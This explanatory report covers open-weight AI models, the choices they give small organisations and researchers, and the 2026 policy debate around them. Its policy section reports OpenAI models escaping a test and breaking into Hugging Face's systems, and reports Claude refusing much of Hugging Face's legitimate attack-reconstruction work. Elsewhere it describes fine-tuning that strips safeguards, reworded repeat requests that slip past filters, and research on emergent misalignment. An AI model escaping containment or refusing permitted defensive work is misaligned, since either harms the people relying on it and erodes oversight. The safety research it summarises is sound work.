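# Open-weight AI rules and access for smaller organisations

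## What is an open-weight model, and how can a small organisation use one?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone can download, alter and run on their own choice of computer. DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, Mistral in France, and Meta and OpenAI in the United States have all published such models. Most of the best-known AI products use closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude, which customers can pay to use but cannot download. Governments are debating whether to restrict the most capable open-weight models, because anyone, including criminals, can download them. Small companies, university groups, charities and public bodies have a particular stake in that debate because they cannot afford to develop a leading model and can only use what someone else has built. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of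 developing such a model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

For example, a ten-person company that handles pension claims might want a model to read customers' letters and medical certificates, pick out the relevant facts and draft replies. The documents are confidential, and the company has no machine-learning engineer.

### Weights, and what running a model means

Today's leading models are neural networks, which are made of layers of small, connected calculating units. Each connection has a strength, expressed as a number called a weight. During training, developers feed the network enormous amounts of text, and each time it predicts badly, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that it does a little better next time. The main stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. The result is a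 set of files containing billions of weights. Anyone who has those files and a program that does the arithmetic in the right order has the model.

Running a model, which engineers call inference, means putting text in and calculating a reply from the weights. Both the input and the reply are divided into tokens, chunks that average about three quarters of an English word, and suppliers usually charge by the token. Running a model does not change its weights. Customers' medical histories in the company's claims letters can enter the weights only if somebody trains the model on those letters. Confidentiality therefore depends on whose computer does the calculation and what the owner of that computer keeps.

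### Open-weight, open-source and closed

People often say "open source" when they mean only that the weights are downloadable. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, requires more of AI systems. Under its Open Source AI Definition, people must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must also publish the complete code for training and running it, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Most downloadable models don't meet this definition because their developers publish the weights but withhold the training code and data. Some, such as Meta's Llama models, also have restrictive licences.

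The pension company would lose little by not having the training data, because it wants to adapt a finished model. According to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), such users gain little from a full account of how the weights were produced. The company does need to read the licence, which may limit commercial use.

There are also intermediate arrangements. Some developers offer only an app, and some let customers adapt a model without giving them the weights. In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue that every component of an AI system, from the chips and the data to the weights and the operating records, has its own degree of openness. They think lawmakers who see openness as all or nothing are more likely to consider an outright ban. The present dispute is almost entirely about the weights.

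### Fine-tuning, distillation and safeguards

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The pension company could collect a few hundred old claims with the replies its staff wrote, train a model on them and get drafts in its house style. In that case customer information does influence the weights, so the fine-tuned files need the same protection as the documents.

Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate the answers of a strong "teacher" model. DeepSeek fine-tuned its V3 model on outputs from its R1 model, reportedly for about $10,000, excluding V3's original training. Distillation can give a small organisation a model that does one job well and costs little to run.

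Safeguards are measures against misuse. Developers train some of them into the weights, so that the model refuses to write a computer virus, for instance. Others work outside the model, such as filters that block dangerous requests or replies, and monitoring for suspicious accounts. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave the external safeguards off, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes as trivial. The trained-in safeguards come with the download, but fine-tuning can remove them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which training on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods for making a model forget hazardous knowledge.

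Further training can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. The same framework, which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, cites evidence that even ordinary, harmless training data can do this. The pension company's letter-writing model may therefore refuse fewer harmful requests than the model it was built from.

### Three routes for a ten-person company

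An organisation can use **a closed model through an API**, an interface through which its software sends requests to a model on someone else's computers. The supplier receives every document the organisation sends. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, OpenAI does not train on API customers' material unless they opt in, but by default it keeps logs, which may contain prompts and replies, for up to 30 days to detect abuse. Customers can apply for zero data retention, but OpenAI decides who gets it and may later make particular models ineligible. Anthropic has a firmer rule for its strongest models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six for which the default is to store data for at least 30 days, even when customers use them through another company's cloud.

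The logs exist because some misuse can be hard to detect from a single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who tries the same request hundreds of times, with small changes of wording, to see whether any version gets through. A filter that judges each request alone may miss the attempt. Many customers in regulated industries still found the storage hard to accept, and Anthropic worked out an alternative with more than 100 customers and a group whose members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes this alternative, in which the stored data can stay in the customer's own cloud account and warnings go to the customer's staff. A ten-person company may request the same arrangement, but it has no security team to receive the warnings.

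The supplier also decides how long the model stays available. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster shutdown, while Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets the minimum at 60 days. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5, released in August 2025, on 11 December 2026, along with customers' fine-tuned versions of it. It is also ending self-serve fine-tuning. New users have had no access since May 2026, and existing customers will not be able to start new jobs from 6 January 2027.

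The supplier applies the safeguards, and the company can add its own checks but cannot loosen the supplier's. The company pays by the token, so it owes nothing for idle hours. The supplier pays for the chips, electricity and engineers.

An organisation can use an open-weight model through **hosted inference**, where a third party, typically a cloud company, runs a published model and sells access to it, again usually by the token. For the pension company, this is much like using the closed API. The documents still leave the company, and the host sees them and keeps what its contract allows. The model's developer does not see them unless it is also the host.

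Hosts can drop a model at shorter notice than suppliers of closed models give. DigitalOcean's *Model Support Policy* allows 14 days between the first warning and the day when requests fail. But a customer can then move to another host that offers the same weights, or download them, and neither is possible when a supplier retires a closed model. Results may differ after a move because some hosts run compressed versions, which are faster but may be less precise. The host pays for the hardware, can filter and monitor use of the model, and can refuse customers. The developer paid for training but earns nothing from the hosting unless a licence or contract provides for it.

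**Self-hosting.** The company downloads the weights and runs them on hardware that it owns or rents. If the machine is in its own office, only its staff see the documents. On a rented server, the documents are again on someone else's equipment, but the provider is selling computing time and has no need to log prompts. No one else can change or withdraw the company's copy of the model, but the company has to install new versions itself to get any fixes. It is also responsible for access controls, security updates and any safeguards beyond those in the weights. The weights are often free, but the company pays for the hardware even when there are no claims to process, and for someone who can keep it running. The largest models need more computing power and skill than a ten-person office has.

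The strongest privacy argument for open weights applies fully only to self-hosting, the most demanding of the three options. The main benefit of hosted inference is a choice of suppliers.

### What a publisher cannot undo or see

The policy dispute arises because nobody can recall published weights and their publisher cannot monitor what people do with them. A developer that keeps a model closed can still open it later. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, can take a model off its pages, and Bengio and colleagues regard that as a significant barrier to casual misusers. Determined misusers can look for a copy elsewhere. The supplier of a closed model can also fix a flaw for every customer at once, while the publisher of an open one can only issue a new version and hope that people adopt it.

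Anthropic stores prompts for a month to find misuse, but the publisher of an open-weight model cannot see such misuse. Tse and colleagues describe watermarks and fingerprints that might help to trace outputs or altered copies, but these are harder to maintain once the weights are public. A company that sells hosted inference can still monitor its own customers, so misuse is completely hidden only where people run the model themselves.

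The pension company values its open-weight model because no supplier can take the model away or read customers' letters. For the same reasons, no supplier can cut off or monitor someone who downloads the model to attack a hospital.

### Marginal risk

Whether releasing a model does harm depends on its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. Suppose attackers using existing models can complete 40 of 100 test break-ins, and a new open-weight model would let them complete 43. If the test is a rough measure of danger, the marginal risk is the three extra break-ins. Blocking the release would prevent those three, but attackers could still complete the other 40.

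Bengio and colleagues point out that a weakness of this measure is that small increases add up. If ten releases in a row each add three break-ins, the total rises from 40 to 70, but a regulator who compared each model only with the previous one would have found no release worth stopping.

Choosing the two sides of the comparison is also hard. The baseline should include a closed model's capabilities only to the extent that attackers can get past its safeguards. The new model should be tested after the kind of fine-tuning a skilled team could do, since the published version may refuse tasks that an altered one performs. Tse and colleagues observe that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with such baselines.

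### Rules on release, on hosting and on use

A rule on release binds whoever publishes the weights. It might require tests beforehand, or forbid publishing models above some level of ability. The pension company publishes nothing, so the rule places no duties on it. But if the developer cannot meet the conditions, the model never becomes available for hosted inference or self-hosting, and the company is left with the closed API. A rule can have this effect without an explicit ban. Nobel and colleagues argue that California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have imposed duties after release that no publisher of open weights could fulfil, because a publisher cannot update copies that other people hold. A small organisation that fine-tunes a model and shares the result also becomes a publisher, so a rule written with large developers in mind may apply to it.

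Developers can release a model in stages. Z.ai says it first let vetted security partners examine its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings, then widened access and opened an API, and published the full weights only after completing safety evaluations.

A rule on hosting applies to intermediaries, meaning the sites that distribute model files and the cloud companies that run models for customers. Lawmakers could require the sites to remove versions altered for harm, or require the cloud companies to check who their customers are and watch for attacks. If the pension company uses hosted inference, such a rule would mean paperwork, higher prices or more logging of its documents. If it runs the model on its own machine, the rule would affect it only when it downloads the weights.

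A rule on use binds whoever runs a model or relies on its output. Duties to protect customer data are one example. Another would be a limit on which open models government agencies may use, and American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate* mentions speculation that a US executive order could impose one. Rules on use can apply directly to the pension company whichever of the three routes it takes, and its ten people would have to share the work of complying. These rules leave the model available for every purpose they do not forbid. They are hard to enforce, though, because someone planning a break-in already intends to ignore the law.

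### Why the question became urgent in 2026

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that open-weight models now trail the best closed models by only several months. In 2026, the best closed models became so capable at cyberattacks that Anthropic limited its Mythos models to approved partners. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Brookings, Hugging Face asked Claude to help reconstruct the attack, but Claude refused much of the work because it resembled hacking. The company then used a version of Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 instead and kept the sensitive data on its own infrastructure. Meanwhile, Chinese models such as Kimi K3 were gaining American users, and the Trump administration began considering ways to stop US companies from using them, including trade restrictions on the laboratories that make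 them. In July, more than 20 companies signed a letter warning against "premature restrictions" on open models.

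## Why do small companies want downloadable models protected?

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a July letter against "premature restrictions", sets out the commercial case for open weights. Twenty-five companies and organisations signed Nvidia's original version on 24 July, and Microsoft's copy had more than 270 signatories by 3 August.

The signatories make three claims that matter to smaller organisations. Open weights let a startup, university or public body build on an advanced model without training one. Suppliers face more competition, which lowers prices. Customers also keep control, because their data stays with them and no single provider can lock them in. Each claim can be true without the others. For example, a company that builds on a closed API also avoids training a model, but it has no protection if the supplier withdraws the one it uses.

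### What the groups ask for

The signatories do not name any bill they support or oppose. They ask policymakers to widen startups' and researchers' access to compute (the chips that train and run models) and to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods. They also want lawmakers to pursue unlawful copying of closed models without restricting distillation in general. They concede that developers lose control of weights after releasing them and that altered versions are hard to trace. They still think a ban would be the wrong response, partly because defenders against cyberattacks need models comparable to the attackers'.

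The Business Software Alliance (BSA) is a trade group for makers of business software, with OpenAI and Microsoft among its members, according to MLex's *Business Software Alliance calls for US AI law 'preemption with precision'*. In BSA's August 2026 post *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem*, chief executive Victoria Espinel asks the government for guidance on checking where an open model came from and whether anyone has tampered with its files. The pension company could use such guidance, since it has no engineer to work out how to do these checks. Espinel also wants public money for shared defensive tools. In July, BSA (2026) told the Senate Commerce Committee that it would accept narrow safeguards for frontier models that pose national security risks. In early December, it again urged lawmakers to preserve access to open weights, as Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges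 lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has the most detailed programme for public spending. Its paper *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026) proposes a National AI Competitiveness Institute that would offer researchers and startups affordable computing, data and testing tools. It also proposes that governments pay for open models for particular uses and require some research grant recipients to publish their data and results openly. Some states already provide public computing. New York is developing Empire AI, a computing cluster for research institutions, and Florida's HiPerGator serves researchers and students at the University of Florida. Neither would help the pension company, and the proposed institute would help it only if it counted as a startup.

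BSA and Andreessen Horowitz both ask for neutral procurement, meaning that a government agency should not reject a product because it contains an open model. This matters to a small firm that sells software to a city or a ministry. Espinel wants agencies to compare products on performance, security and fitness for purpose. Ramaswamy and Perault add that agencies should count the full cost of ownership, including support, upgrades and moving data, and insist on interfaces that let them change supplier. They also want more than neutrality, pointing out that more developers would choose open source if the government signalled that it typically prefers it.

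Both groups would regulate how people use models without restricting their release. Ramaswamy and Perault argue that the business that brings a product to customers will usually be responsible for any harm, and that open-source developers should not be liable for misuse by others. They also oppose laws that are impossible to comply with, such as a duty to revoke an irrevocable licence. These positions would protect the supply of open models, but they would also shift responsibility from developers, many of which are large, to the many small companies that build on their models. If the pension company's system gave a customer wrong advice, the company would be responsible, even though it had never seen the training data.

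The Little Tech Association, a new group that represents nearly 200 startups, wrote to the president and senior officials after reports of a possible ban on Chinese models. The letter asked for strong American open-weight models and continued access to foreign ones, according to HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*. The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* reports that the group's executive director, Harry Godfrey, wants the lightest measures that would address real security concerns. A White House official told reporters that talk of a ban was "baseless speculation".

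### Entry without training a model

Open weights let organisations build on models they could never have trained. In June 2026 the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model it had built on Alibaba's Qwen, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). Singapore's national model also builds on Qwen.

Open weights and closed APIs both spare the pension company the cost of training a model, so open weights are worth protecting on this ground only if they offer something that an API does not. They may cost less for routine tasks, and they allow deeper changes to the model. In *Open-Access AI*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) are sceptical of many claims for openness, but they agree that open models lower the engineering cost of building a product and free the builder from a supplier's restrictions and uncertain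 prices.

Small businesses that only want to use AI can already do so through closed services. OpenAI's *AI is becoming a first hire for small businesses* estimates that at least four million people in the United States used ChatGPT in March 2026 to plan, start, run or grow a business. Most ran businesses such as consulting practices, online shops and restaurants rather than founding technology companies. OpenAI is counting its own users and has a reason to publicise the number, but it is hard to believe that so many people would use ChatGPT for business if small businesses needed downloadable weights to get started.

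The claim is more convincing for startups that sell AI products, because their bill for using another company's model grows with every customer. Suhail Doshi, founder of the startup Particle and a member of the Little Tech Association, predicted that a ban on Chinese open models would make hundreds of companies "instantly die". This is one founder's guess, and its accuracy depends partly on how many companies build on such models.

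### How many small firms use open-weight models?

The most direct evidence comes from *U.S. 2025 Small Tech Business AI Survey Findings* (2025) by ACT, a trade association for small technology firms. The polling company TechnoMetrica surveyed owners and senior managers of 516 US technology companies for ACT in August 2025. Each company had at most 250 employees and revenue below $35 million. Of the companies that used AI, 86% used ChatGPT and 20% used open-source or local models. Of those that developed AI products, 66% used OpenAI's models and 27% used open-source or local ones such as Llama or Mistral.

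Technology companies are more likely than other small firms to employ someone who can run a model, so the share among small businesses in general is probably lower. On the other hand, the survey predates the strong open models of 2026, and managers may not know that software they buy contains an open model. Data analysis, security and software development were the most common uses of AI that companies reported to ACT, but the results do not separate uses of open models from uses of closed ones.

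SlashData, a research firm, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and signed the July letter, got a very different result in May 2026. They surveyed 1,494 developers around the world who were adding AI to their applications. Open models were adopted more often than closed ones (79% to 71%) but reached production, the version that real users get, less often (51% to 63%). At small businesses, the production gap nearly disappears. Closed models reached production 54% of the time there and 73% at large enterprises, while open models stayed between 53% and 57% at every size of company. So small firms do not seem to find open models any harder to put to use than closed ones. However, the survey counted developers, and a company where one developer has adopted an open model does not necessarily depend on it.

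Two other surveys show heavy use. McKinsey's *Open source in the age of AI* reports that 63% of organisations use an open-source AI model. The survey covered more than 700 technology leaders and senior developers in 41 countries, and the Mozilla Foundation was one of its partners, according to The Innovator's *Why Companies Are Embracing Open Source AI*. The 63% figure covers organisations of all sizes, but the Linux Foundation, another signatory of the July letter, found that smaller businesses adopt open models at higher rates than large ones, according to Tech Newsday's *Open Source AI Adoption Surges With Cost Savings*. The Linux Foundation's Matt White said that open models let startups compete on their applications when they might otherwise face barriers to access.

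A July 2026 letter from US senators, which Senator Cotton's office published, cites an estimate that nearly 80% of US startups build applications on Chinese models. Ramaswamy and Perault give the same percentage, but only for developers who already build with open-source tools. If 27% of small technology firms that develop AI products use open models, and 80% of those use Chinese ones, then about 22% of small technology firms developing AI products use Chinese models. That is only a rough estimate because the 27% and 80% figures come from different populations, but the senators' figure could easily be several times too high.

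Download counts are bigger still and harder to interpret. *The ATOM Report* (2026) credits Meta's models with 476 million downloads, second only to Qwen. Yet their share of tokens processed through hosted inference fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by that August. Automated systems can download the same file many times, and a single copy may serve thousands of people or nobody. The counts also do not show whether a bank, a student or a ten-person company downloaded the model.

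Data on hosted inference measures actual use. Much of it comes from OpenRouter, which lets developers send requests to models from many suppliers. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Chinese open models went from less than 2% of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. But OpenRouter's users have chosen a service built for switching between models, and its figures leave out requests sent directly to OpenAI or Anthropic and models run on a company's own machines. A few heavy users can also dominate a count of tokens.

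Payment records have the opposite weakness. Ramp's *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) covers more than 50,000 businesses, of which 50.4% were paying for AI, and JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) tracks small firms' payments to AI services from 2019 to 2025. Neither includes free downloads, and a company that rents a server to run an open model may look like any other cloud customer. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Small Businesses Take AI Wins to Capitol Hill* (2026), 78% of small businesses that use AI say limits on access would slow their growth. The question was about AI in general, so the result doesn't specifically support open weights.

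The best estimate is that between a fifth and just over a quarter of small US technology firms used open models in August 2025. The share may well have grown since then.

### Competition among suppliers

Firms that never download a model can still benefit from open weights if competition lowers prices. Hosts that sell the same open model have to compete on price and service, and its developer has to compete with other developers' open models.

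Developers compete strongly. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that no single model received more than 25% of open-model tokens, and that five to seven models shared most of the use fairly evenly. New models often reached large-scale use within weeks. *The ATOM Report* found that DeepSeek's two main models fell from as much as 75.6% of inference tokens on OpenRouter in June 2025 to 31.1% in January 2026. Customers evidently switch when something better appears. An ordinary company would switch less readily, because it has to retest its prompts and procedures on the new model.

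It is harder to show that open models hold down the price of closed ones. Fortune (2026) reports that DoorDash, a delivery company that signed the July letter, plans to keep its most sensitive work with an American provider and give routine analysis to Chinese open models because they are much cheaper. A closed supplier must cut its price or lose that routine work. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) suggests that wider use of open models could turn AI into something like a commodity and reduce the profit margins of OpenAI and Anthropic, while restrictions could raise the cost of access.

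Closed suppliers also compete with one another. In Ramp's data, Anthropic's share of paying AI customers rose from 16.7% to 30.6% in one quarter, while OpenAI's fell from 36.8% to 35.2%. But the market still has two very large sellers, and open models give small buyers an alternative if both raise prices.

### Control, and the suspension of June 2026

The July signatories promise customers control over their data, and many small firms say they want it. Data security and privacy was the most common concern in ACT's survey, named by 58%. Yet 86% of the AI users among them used ChatGPT. DoorDash's plan to send sensitive work to the closed provider and routine work to the open model also conflicts with the privacy argument. Companies get the full privacy benefit only if they host the model themselves, and a company without the staff to secure its own server may reasonably trust a supplier's contract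 more.

Open weights protect companies better against lock-in. A company that fine-tunes an open model keeps the resulting files, whereas one that fine-tunes a closed model through an API never receives the weights and depends on the supplier to keep the model running. But as Nobel and colleagues point out, a company using an open model still has to redo its adjustments each time the underlying model advances.

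Sudden withdrawal was mostly a theoretical worry until 12 June 2026. That afternoon, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, the company could not sort its users by nationality in real time. It therefore disabled both models for every customer that evening. Its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

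A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) that the department used its powers over national security exports. The United States had previously applied such export controls to AI chips but never to a model.

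Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. It understood that officials had learned of a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and argued that the technique had exposed only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find. Whoever was right, customers got no notice, although Anthropic normally promises at least 60 days before it retires a model. Buying through another company did not protect customers from the cutoff. Amazon's cloud business said Anthropic had asked it to cut off "all users in all regions", LBC (2026) reported.

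The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to customers the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. A few organisations with government approval had regained access to Mythos 5 a week earlier. In the same period, OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved customers at the government's request.

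Competitors used the order to market their own models. The day after it was issued, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and promoted it as a model that any business in any country could download and run. Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, advertised its Fugu Ultra model as free from the risk of export controls.

The suspension shows that a small company can lose access to a closed model overnight, even if the company did nothing wrong and its supplier did not choose to cut it off. A copy of GLM-5.2 on the company's own server would have kept working. How much that would have helped depends on the task. A business that drafts letters could have switched to one of Anthropic's older models the same evening, with some retesting and loss of quality. A business whose product needed Fable 5's abilities would have struggled to find any substitute, since the best open models were some months behind.

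A company with a downloaded copy of a model does not depend on its supplier's permission, but it still has to obey the law. Governments can order a host to remove a model or forbid businesses to use it. The Little Tech Association wrote its letter because startups feared such restrictions.

### Who gains from open weights

Much of the support for open weights comes from companies that would profit from them. Nvidia sells chips, and Axios observes that every additional model people run can add to demand for them. Dell sells servers, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power, and Hugging Face, Together AI and Fireworks AI host models that other companies paid to train. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in startups whose costs fall when good models are free. The two firms also helped launch the American Innovators Network, a self-described alliance for small technology startups,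 so three of the 25 original signatures come from connected organisations.

Many small startups signed the later version. No university or hospital did, although the signatories speak for both. Respondents to ACT's survey were less hostile to rules than the trade groups' language might suggest. Of those respondents, 54% expected regulation to speed AI adoption by building clarity and trust, and 19% expected it to slow adoption.

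The companies on the other side have interests too. Anthropic, which has not signed, sells access to closed models and would face less competition if the government restricted open ones. Doshi made this point when he called a ban "great for Anthropic". But business models do not fully explain who signed, since Google and OpenAI both did and earn most of their AI revenue from closed models.

A claim can be true even when the people making it stand to profit. Nvidia would profit from customers being able to move a model from one host to another, but anyone can verify that this is possible by moving one. Brookings, which did not sign the letter, also regards obstacles to American open-weight developers as a serious mistake. Interests are more useful for identifying what people leave out. The July signatories say a lot about the price of closed models but very little about who will pay for the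 hardware and staff that an open one needs. They do ask for public compute, which would help startups with that problem and would also bring public orders for chips and cloud services.

### Does publishing weights spread power?

A deeper objection, from Nobel and colleagues, is that a company can publish its weights and still keep control. Their example is Meta, whose Llama models were the leading open models when they wrote in 2024. An outsider could fine-tune Llama 2 but could not have turned it into Llama 3, because Meta had not published the training data. With open-source software, by contrast, Apple could build the foundation of its own operating system from code that others had written.

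Meta decided what the next model could do and on what terms others could use it. Its licence for Llama 3.2 required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. Nobel and colleagues foresaw a market in which a few giants make the basic models and many client companies take the risk of finding profitable uses for them. They compared this with Chromium, Google's open-source browser project. Rivals such as Microsoft build their browsers on Chromium, but it still gives Google great influence over the web.

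The cost of computing power adds to the problem. Training a successor costs far more than a small firm can raise, and running a large model is also expensive, so many users of open weights rent computing power from the same few cloud companies. Nobel and colleagues say less about distribution, where large suppliers also have an advantage. ChatGPT was the most common AI tool among ACT's small firms, followed by Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, whose makers already supply much of the software in an ordinary office.

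Events since 2024 partly answer this. Meta's hold on the market for open models was weak. Its share of hosted use collapsed within months, and in April 2026 it released its first closed model, Muse Spark. *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, from aicentral, reports that five other major laboratories had filled the gap by then. One developer cannot dictate terms to its users for long when several others are giving away models of similar quality. The pension company doesn't need to be able to build the next model, as long as it can switch suppliers if its present one raises prices or shuts down.

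That reply depends on several developers continuing to publish. *The ATOM Report* found that a changing group of Chinese companies had taken Llama's place in hosted use. Those companies can stop releasing weights, as Meta did with Muse Spark. Rio de Janeiro can keep its copy of Qwen forever, but Alibaba will decide whether to release a better version. The reply also does not address the concentration of computing power. BSA, Andreessen Horowitz and the July signatories ask for public investment in AI research or computing, and Ramaswamy and Perault say that many researchers and startups could not otherwise afford the computing they need.

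## What can researchers do with weights that they cannot do through an API?

University researchers want downloadable models for different reasons than the pension company does. An API returns text, but researchers with the weights can also examine and alter the numbers a model calculates while producing that text, retrain the model, and keep the same version for years. Only some research needs this access, and much of it can use a small or old model. How much science would lose from a limit on the newest releases depends on how much research needs the weights of large, recent models.

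### Reading and changing internal activity

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers look for patterns in these activations that match recognisable concepts, such as honesty. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues knew of no closed model whose supplier reveals its activations, so they rule out this kind of work on closed models in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026).

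In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu and colleagues used activations to keep models behaving like the helpful assistants their developers intended. They collected 912,000 samples of models answering questions, either in their default manner or while playing some other character, and measured how far the activations lay along a single direction, the "Assistant Axis". They set a floor at the 25th percentile of those measurements. While the model runs, their method raises any value below the floor to the floor and leaves higher values unchanged. If h is the list of activations at one layer, v the direction (with length one) and τ the floor, the method replaces h with h + max(0, τ − h·v)v. The method had a useful effect only when they applied it at several layers simultaneously.

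Other researchers soon found a limit to the method. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) examines Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, one of the models that Lu and colleagues had used, and compares its normal activity in different languages with the English floor. The floor did not carry over. In a language whose normal activity already lies below it, the method would alter replies that needed no correction. Neither team needed Alibaba's permission or help, because the weights were public.

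Weights also let researchers see the probability a language model gives to every possible next token. Many tests compare two of these probabilities. In an example from Michaelov and colleagues, a camper who has forgotten her pillow stuffs an old sweater instead. A model with some grasp of the physical world should rate "leaves" as a likelier filling than "water", even if it would have generated neither. Some APIs show the probabilities of the words a model generates, but Michaelov and colleagues knew of no current closed model that provides them for words the researcher chooses.

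### Studying what fine-tuning does

Researchers have found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, can make it misaligned, meaning it also behaves in harmful or unintended ways on unrelated tasks. This matters to anyone who fine-tunes a model, including small companies.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes one such experiment on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers fine-tuned the model on risky financial data, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. They then found a direction associated with honesty in the original model's activations and shifted the fine-tuned model's activations along it. Two versions of this correction cut the rate to 24.2% and 20.8%. The corrected model was also more honest than the original on a separate test.

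Smaller models can be enough for this work. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) studied models with 1 to 3 billion weights from four families. After fine-tuning them on insecure code, the researchers could use one direction in the last layer to distinguish misaligned activity from normal activity with 99.6% separability. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not show the same pattern, which suggests that the content of the training caused it. The researchers recommend adding such a check to the tests run after fine-tuning, but they tried only one kind of bad training data and no large models.

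Some fine-tuning research does not need weights if the supplier sells fine-tuning as a service. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1 on insecure code and had the resulting model write sequences of numbers. Models trained on those numbers could also become misaligned, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

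Another laboratory would now find that experiment hard to repeat. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. It had already closed its fine-tuning service to new customers, and since July it has also excluded past customers who had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.

### Repeating an experiment

Suppliers of closed models can change them without telling the researchers who use them. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether a model can recognise prime numbers, in which results from the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by as much as 60%. A closed product may also contain hidden instructions, filters or a search tool, so a researcher cannot be sure which part produced a result.

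*Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest count of research affected by the retirement of closed models. It covers 74,029 papers on language technology published since 2018, of which 20,575 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 71.6% of those 20,575 relied on at least one version that its supplier had retired or marked for retirement, and 34.3% relied on at least one that had been shut down. For 1,348 papers, every closed model they used from these companies had been shut down. Only 14% of mentions of closed models named the exact version, so even when a model is still available, a reader may not know which version to test.

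The few attempts to repeat studies that used commercial models have gone badly. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) reports on such studies in software engineering. Only five were fit to run again, and the researchers could not fully reproduce any of them, despite up to 30 attempts at each. Five studies are too few to show how much of the failure was due to the models and how much to poor record-keeping.

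A downloaded model stays the same until its user changes it. Dong and colleagues relied on this when they used Google's open-weight Gemma to read the papers and a Qwen model to check the results. Hardware and software settings can still affect a model's answers, and open weights alone are not enough to repeat the original training. Michaelov and colleagues point to fully open models such as Pythia and OLMo for studying how training data shapes behaviour.

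### When a closed model will do, and when only the strongest will

Michaelov and colleagues object to general claims about how a closed model performs or why, but they accept three uses of closed models in research. If a model writes a mathematical proof, readers can check the proof without knowing anything about the model. A closed model is also enough to show that AI can do some task. Researchers who study how AI affects people should usually study the products people use, most of which are closed.

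Researchers need the newest models when those models are what they are studying. They cannot learn what a 2026 model can do in a cyberattack by studying a 2024 model, for example. They also need to test safety methods on strong models, since a pattern that is clear in a model with 3 billion weights may be hard to separate from others in one a hundred times larger. But they can develop a method on small models and check it on a few large ones, so for this work they need an occasional release of a strong model more than a constant supply.

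### How much academic work uses open weights?

Academic researchers rely on open-weight models far more than small businesses appear to. Of the papers in Dong and colleagues' collection published since 2023, 53.6% used at least one open-weight model, 47.8% used a closed model from one of the three main suppliers, and many used both.

Language technology is an unusual field, but other sciences show a similar pattern. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million scientific articles for language models that researchers had used in their studies, excluding help with writing. In the first half of 2026, 87.2% of papers that used several families of models included an open one, but these papers often compare models, so they would usually include open ones anyway. Papers that used only one family are better evidence of what researchers prefer. Of these, 44.0% used an open family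 and 44.2% used GPT.

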